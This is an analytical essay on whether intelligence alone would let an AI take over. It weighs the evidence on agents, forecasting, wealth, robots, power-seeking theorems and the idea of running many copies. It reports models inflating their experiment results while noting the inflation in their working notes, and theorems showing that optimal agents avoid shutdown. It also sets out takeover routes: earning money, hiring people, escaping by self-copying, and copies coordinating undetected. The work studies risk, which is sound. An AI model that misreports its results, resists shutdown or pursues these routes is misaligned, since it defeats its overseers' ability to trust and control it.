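Success also seems to be lower when real employers set the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that for 80% success, estimates based on METR's measurements give a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data do, and 41 times as long as Google's. He derives the METR figures from scores on Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but that step alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

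Success varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. Part of this gap may be because the second kind of task is harder for everyone. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March could reflect better choices of task as well as better agents.

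These figures cover little strategy. High-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' activity, according to eWeek's article on OpenAI's findings, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent working against its supervisors could not ask them for that help, though another copy of the agent might provide some of it.

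Inventing something new is a stricter test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to develop a better way of training a language model. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to think of an idea, implement it, run experiments and interpret the results.

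GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, and both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still failed to match it, so finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

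This design tests several things that a takeover plan needs, including choosing a direction, sticking with it and abandoning it when the evidence is bad. But it covers only one research problem, and a model might do much better on another. The models also inflated their reports to the people checking their work, but the checkers had the notes and the results and discovered the deception. An agent planning a takeover would have to deceive people who could make similar checks.

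Choosing between ideas before anyone knows the results is a separate skill. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best recent models reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

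*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored about as well as guessing and one scored worse. With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by five percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing, and the newer models may not be worse than the earlier ones. Still, the newer models were far ahead of older ones on most benchmarks and showed no comparable improvement on this test.

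An agent choosing between plans for gaining power would face the same difficulty, because it would have to judge them before seeing any results. But judging safety research and judging politics take different skills, so a model could be poor at one and good at the other. The researchers' labels are also opinions about which proposal is better, whereas a plan for gaining power can eventually be judged by whether it worked.

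### Forecasting what people will do

Forecasting shows a very different pattern, although it also takes judgement about an open world. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines predict real events (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

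Of these results, those on forecasting probably best support the claim that ability carries over between tasks. The questions were about real events that had not yet happened, so no model could have memorised the answers. Many such events depend on what people decide, and a planner needs to predict such decisions to anticipate how a parliament or a market will behave.

However, a planner has to predict the effects of its own actions, which a forecaster doesn't have to do. Suppose a model correctly gives a government a 90% chance of surviving until the end of the year. It may still be unable to predict whether a leaked document would bring the government down, or whether ministers would trace the leak. Records of past scandals might help, but an AI's own interference would be a new kind of event. AIXI can remain wrong about actions it never takes. A forecaster with an excellent record can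 have the same weakness, because its record contains only events that it did not cause.

A forecasting contest also has no opponent who studies the forecaster. If people learned that an AI was using its predictions against them, they could make themselves harder to predict, for example by choosing at random which of two buildings to guard each night. An intruder that can enter only one building and cannot see the guard would then have a 50% chance of choosing the unguarded one, however well it models the guard. Better forecasting would help the AI only where people failed to randomise or did not know they had an opponent.

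## Money, machines and starting position

An agent that knows how to take over still needs the means to do it, and we cannot infer those means from its universal intelligence score. The score rates a policy across all environments, while wealth, legal standing and access depend on the agent's position in one of them. A computer program, for example, has no body, and it has no money or legal rights unless people give it some.

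### A billion dollars

In an online discussion of Legg and Hutter's definition, one commenter objected that a billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, although nobody would say it made them more intelligent. Another replied that the money is part of the state of the world, and that the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its reasoning.

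The formula supports the second commenter. Suppose one environment starts the agent with nothing, and another is identical except that it starts the agent with a billion dollars. A certain policy has a value of 0.1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Both environments are already in the sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \dots + 2^{-K(\text{poor})} \times 0.1 + 2^{-K(\text{rich})} \times 0.8 + \dots$$

Giving the agent a billion dollars moves it from the first environment to the second. This improves its prospects eightfold but changes no term in the sum. Skill at earning raises the score, since a policy that can make money from nothing has a higher value in the first environment, but the amount of money the agent starts with does not affect it.

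The first commenter then pointed out that the informal definition only mentions a "wide range" of environments. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any country or job, between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when American presidents were born and died helps in far fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. Charisma and physical strength also seem to belong to a person rather than to the world. The second commenter answered that an algorithm can have or learn social skills, but calling one physically strong makes no sense. Wealth arguably fits the informal definition, but the equation doesn't include it.

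Intelligence scores don't measure whether a program has a password or the right to sign a contract. Two copies of a program have the same score even if only one of them manages a bank's payments.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" hides this difference. They replace it with capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute human power to knowledge, tools and technology, and say that modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense superintelligent compared with people who had none of these.

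Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which AI could escape human control. More capable systems might gain more power, and powerful systems might then act against human interests. Many writers on superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent the first step, for example by giving each system only the access it needs and by monitoring what it does. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI's power, such as whether it has authority over a bank account, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

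"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI systems will earn access gradually. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a consequential decision.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, will set the pace of AI adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI tools that predict sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI every day or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

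Asking an AI for advice gives it much less power than handing it a weapon or an account, but these figures suggest that access can spread faster than official procedures would allow. An AI with bad aims might also pretend to be well behaved until it had enough access to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also helps people detect it. Their view seems too confident for systems more capable than the people checking them, though people have the advantage that they can inspect a system's internal workings.

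The AI Futures Project also thinks that avoiding the word "intelligence" makes the debate less clear. It borrows a joke argument that no machine could be larger than a human because size has no single scale. A very long, thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good defence of using the word for very large differences, but it does not show that such differences bring power, since Mozart might not have outlived the shrews if he had been alone and naked in a forest.

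Another reply is that people needed intelligence to invent their tools. If AI systems become good at inventing things, their capability could give them power after a delay. How much power they gained would depend on how long this took and who owned the inventions in the meantime.

### What power-seeking theorems prove

Several mathematical results, known as power-seeking theorems, seem to connect high intelligence with power more directly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and fixed rules determine where each action leads. They define the power of a state s as

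$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\right]$$

Here R is a randomly chosen reward function, V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent with that function could expect from s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. Power is therefore how well an optimal agent starting in s would do on average across the possible reward functions.

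Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state that it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

Suppose the agent reaches a fork. One path leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a choice of three states where it can stay for good. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for environments in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Under most reward functions there, the agent does best by keeping its options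 open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

These theorems take the agent's options as given, so they describe its incentives and not its abilities. If the environment has a door that the agent cannot open, no optimal policy opens it, however large the reward behind it. Turner and colleagues therefore include the condition "if physically possible" when they write that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them.

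Their measure is almost the reverse of the universal intelligence score.

| | Universal intelligence score | Power of a state |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A policy | A position in one environment |
| What it averages over | All computable environments | Possible reward functions |
| What it leaves out | The agent's actual position | The agent's actual skill, since it assumes optimal play |

A takeover requires a good enough combination of skill and position, so we can't tell from either measure alone whether an agent could achieve one. An agent with the highest score could be in a state with almost no power, and a mediocre agent could waste a very powerful position.

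The theorems are also weaker evidence of a dangerous incentive than they first appear. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that they offer no extended argument for moving from the claim that agents avoid shutdown to this one. He adds that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

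Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a different way, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. A real agent would probably see those states as much the same. In that case, the number of states does not determine what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown is much weaker too.

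Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* addresses a different weakness. Because trained systems need not be even approximately optimal, it considers a range of other ways of making decisions. This makes the theory more relevant to real machines, but it is still a theory about which options agents tend to choose.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it always helps us predict behaviour. Suppose one choice keeps outcomes A and B available and another keeps C and D. Without knowing the agent's goals, we cannot say which choice gives it more power. Absolute power would let an agent secure any outcome it wanted, so the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute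 power. The argument that an AI will seek power is therefore strongest when we already assume that it could gain a lot of power.

### Earning money and hiring people

An agent with no money or body might try to earn money online, then pay people to do physical work, and eventually buy or take control of machines.

Evidence on the first stage has changed quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

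This sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes it much more plausible that an AI could earn a living. But the index measures only the work, and an independent agent would also have to find clients, get paid and keep its reputation. If each project had an independent 41.3% chance of success, the agent would satisfy ten clients in a row about once in 7,000 attempts. An agent that could tell which of its results were good would do much better, because it could decline to deliver the others.

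Competition would also limit an AI's income. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by at least a factor of four each year. On that trend, an AI worker that costs $10 an hour to run today would cost about four cents an hour in four years. But everyone else could run the same worker at the same price, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the value of work tends to fall sharply once people automate it. To become rich by working, an AI would need to do something valuable that competing AIs could not.

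Running a business requires more than completing projects. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while the firm Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped the losses, although staff could still talk the system into foolish deals. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and an AI company's employees are unusual customers, so the trials are weak evidence about what current systems could do.

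The AI running the shop had no body, so it paid people to stock the shelves. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model, with researchers' help, got a worker from an online job site to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out machines. Hiring people is probably the easiest way around the lack of a body, because many freelancers already work for clients they never meet.

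An AI can pay workers only if it can hold and spend money. Banks and courts deal with legal persons, and an AI is not one. It would need a person or company to act for it, who could ask questions or keep the money. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the starting funds, the premises and the legal identity. The trial therefore tests whether an AI can manage a business that people have set up for it, and provides much weaker evidence about whether one could start a business against their wishes.

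An AI that wanted independence from its developers would also need computers to run on. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of copying themselves and surviving without permission. It also found that they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. Models have advanced so much since then that the lack of a credible threat in 2025 is little reassurance about current ones. A copy that escaped would still have to pay for computing or use someone else's unnoticed.

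### Robots and independence from people

Hired workers can resign, strike or call the police. As long as an AI needs people to run power stations and make chips, it could not operate for long if they all stopped working at once. An AI that wanted lasting control despite widespread resistance would therefore need either leverage over those workers or machines to replace them.

Such machines are still scarce. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier but still fewer than two for every thousand human workers. At that growth rate, it would take about 62 years to reach a billion robots. If the number doubled every year, it would take less than eight. Most industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements in places that people have arranged for them, so a billion of them could not simply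 replace a billion workers.

More flexible robots are improving. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it still made mistakes. Genewein and colleagues say that physical interfaces and legal constraints will greatly affect what AI can do, but their report excludes predictions about general robotics.

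Self-driving cars suggest that progress could be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a game-playing program can improve within hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can cause serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. The delay may therefore reflect how much data today's machines need, and future ones might need far less. This is a fair point about learning to control a robot, but faster learning does not shorten the time needed to build one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that building robots and refitting factories would be harder than spreading software, though it thinks these obstacles can be overcome.

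A takeover that relies on hired or willing people can avoid this delay, but it leaves those people with some power over the AI. Replacing them with machines would remove that power, but people own almost all the factories that could build the first of those machines.

### Many ordinary copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a takeover might not require superintelligence. Training an AI takes so much computing power that the same computers could afterwards run an enormous number of copies. Suppose that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the computation used in training would be enough to run

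$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is also several hundred million. If each copy were about as capable as a skilled person and they all worked towards the same end, they could earn or steal money, recruit human allies, and eventually run on computers that people could not shut down.

The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation, perhaps because it reasoned at length before acting, there would be about 300,000 copies. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms continued for ten years, people could run more than eight billion copies for every one they can run today. They add that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might be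 far more capable than its members.

If Karnofsky is right, a maximal score is unnecessary for takeover as well as insufficient. The AI copies he describes would each have roughly human ability, which is presumably far below AIXI's. Having many copies would not raise the score of any one of them, because the computers available to an agent, like its money, are part of its environment. The argument from the universal intelligence score relies on exceptional skill and leaves out the large resources that his argument depends on.

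However, the copies would start on their developers' computers, doing work the developers chose. To act together against people, they would need shared aims, a way to coordinate undetected, and enough access to do damage before the developers switched them off. Being copies might make it easier for them to share aims, but it could also make them easier to catch, since people who found a way to detect one disloyal copy could look for the same signs in all the others.

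### People have AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. Any new system that made an attacker more capable could also help the attacker's opponents, who start with nearly all the world's money, weapons and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than follow the machine's advice, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

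The AI Futures Project sees no reason why performance should be limited to the current human level. Specially selected amateurs have beaten the professional pundits who might have seemed the best possible forecasters in 1980, and teams with better tools have since beaten those amateurs. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this is part of their own view, because better tools also raise human ability. So far the evidence does not refute them. The forecasting bots only tied with a team of professionals in summer 2026, although they had been far behind a year earlier. The persuasion experiments hardly test the second prediction, because participants had to make small sacrifices at most. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one test in which persuaded participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and they point out that people often make such donations voluntarily.

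The claim becomes true by definition if "people acting with the help of AI" includes anyone who approves whatever an AI recommends, because no AI could then surpass them. Genewein and colleagues note a similar problem with defining superintelligence by comparison with people, who could in theory match any system by first building an equally good one. They mention an alternative definition, in which a system is superintelligent if it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. People working with such a system would still own their factories and armies, but their judgement would not improve its decisions.

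The head start in resources matters even if human judgement does not. Suppose an AI controls resources R<sub>A</sub> that grow at a rate g<sub>A</sub>, and its human opponents control resources R<sub>H</sub> that grow at a rate g<sub>H</sub>. The AI catches up after a time

$$T = \frac{\ln(R_H / R_A)}{g_A - g_H}$$

If an AI starts with $1 billion and its opponents start with $500 trillion that grows at 5% a year, the AI needs about 20 years to catch up if it doubles its wealth every year, or about 19 months if it doubles its wealth every month. But if people use equally good AI to manage their own resources, both sides' wealth grows at the same rate and the AI never catches up.

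An AI might not need to catch up, since a small group can seize a government without owning most of a country's wealth. It might also steal resources faster than it could earn them, or attack something that is much easier to damage than to protect. The formula shows only that steady economic growth is a slow way to gain control unless the AI has a large and lasting advantage over the AI that other people use.

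It also assumes that the AI people use is on their side. The AI Futures Project compares this problem to espionage. The CIA cannot rely on computer security alone, because one of its employees might be working for Russia. If people defended themselves with copies of the system that was trying to take over, or with other systems that shared its aims, some of the resources counted in R<sub>H</sub> would belong in R<sub>A</sub>. The AI could then close much of the gap without earning anything.
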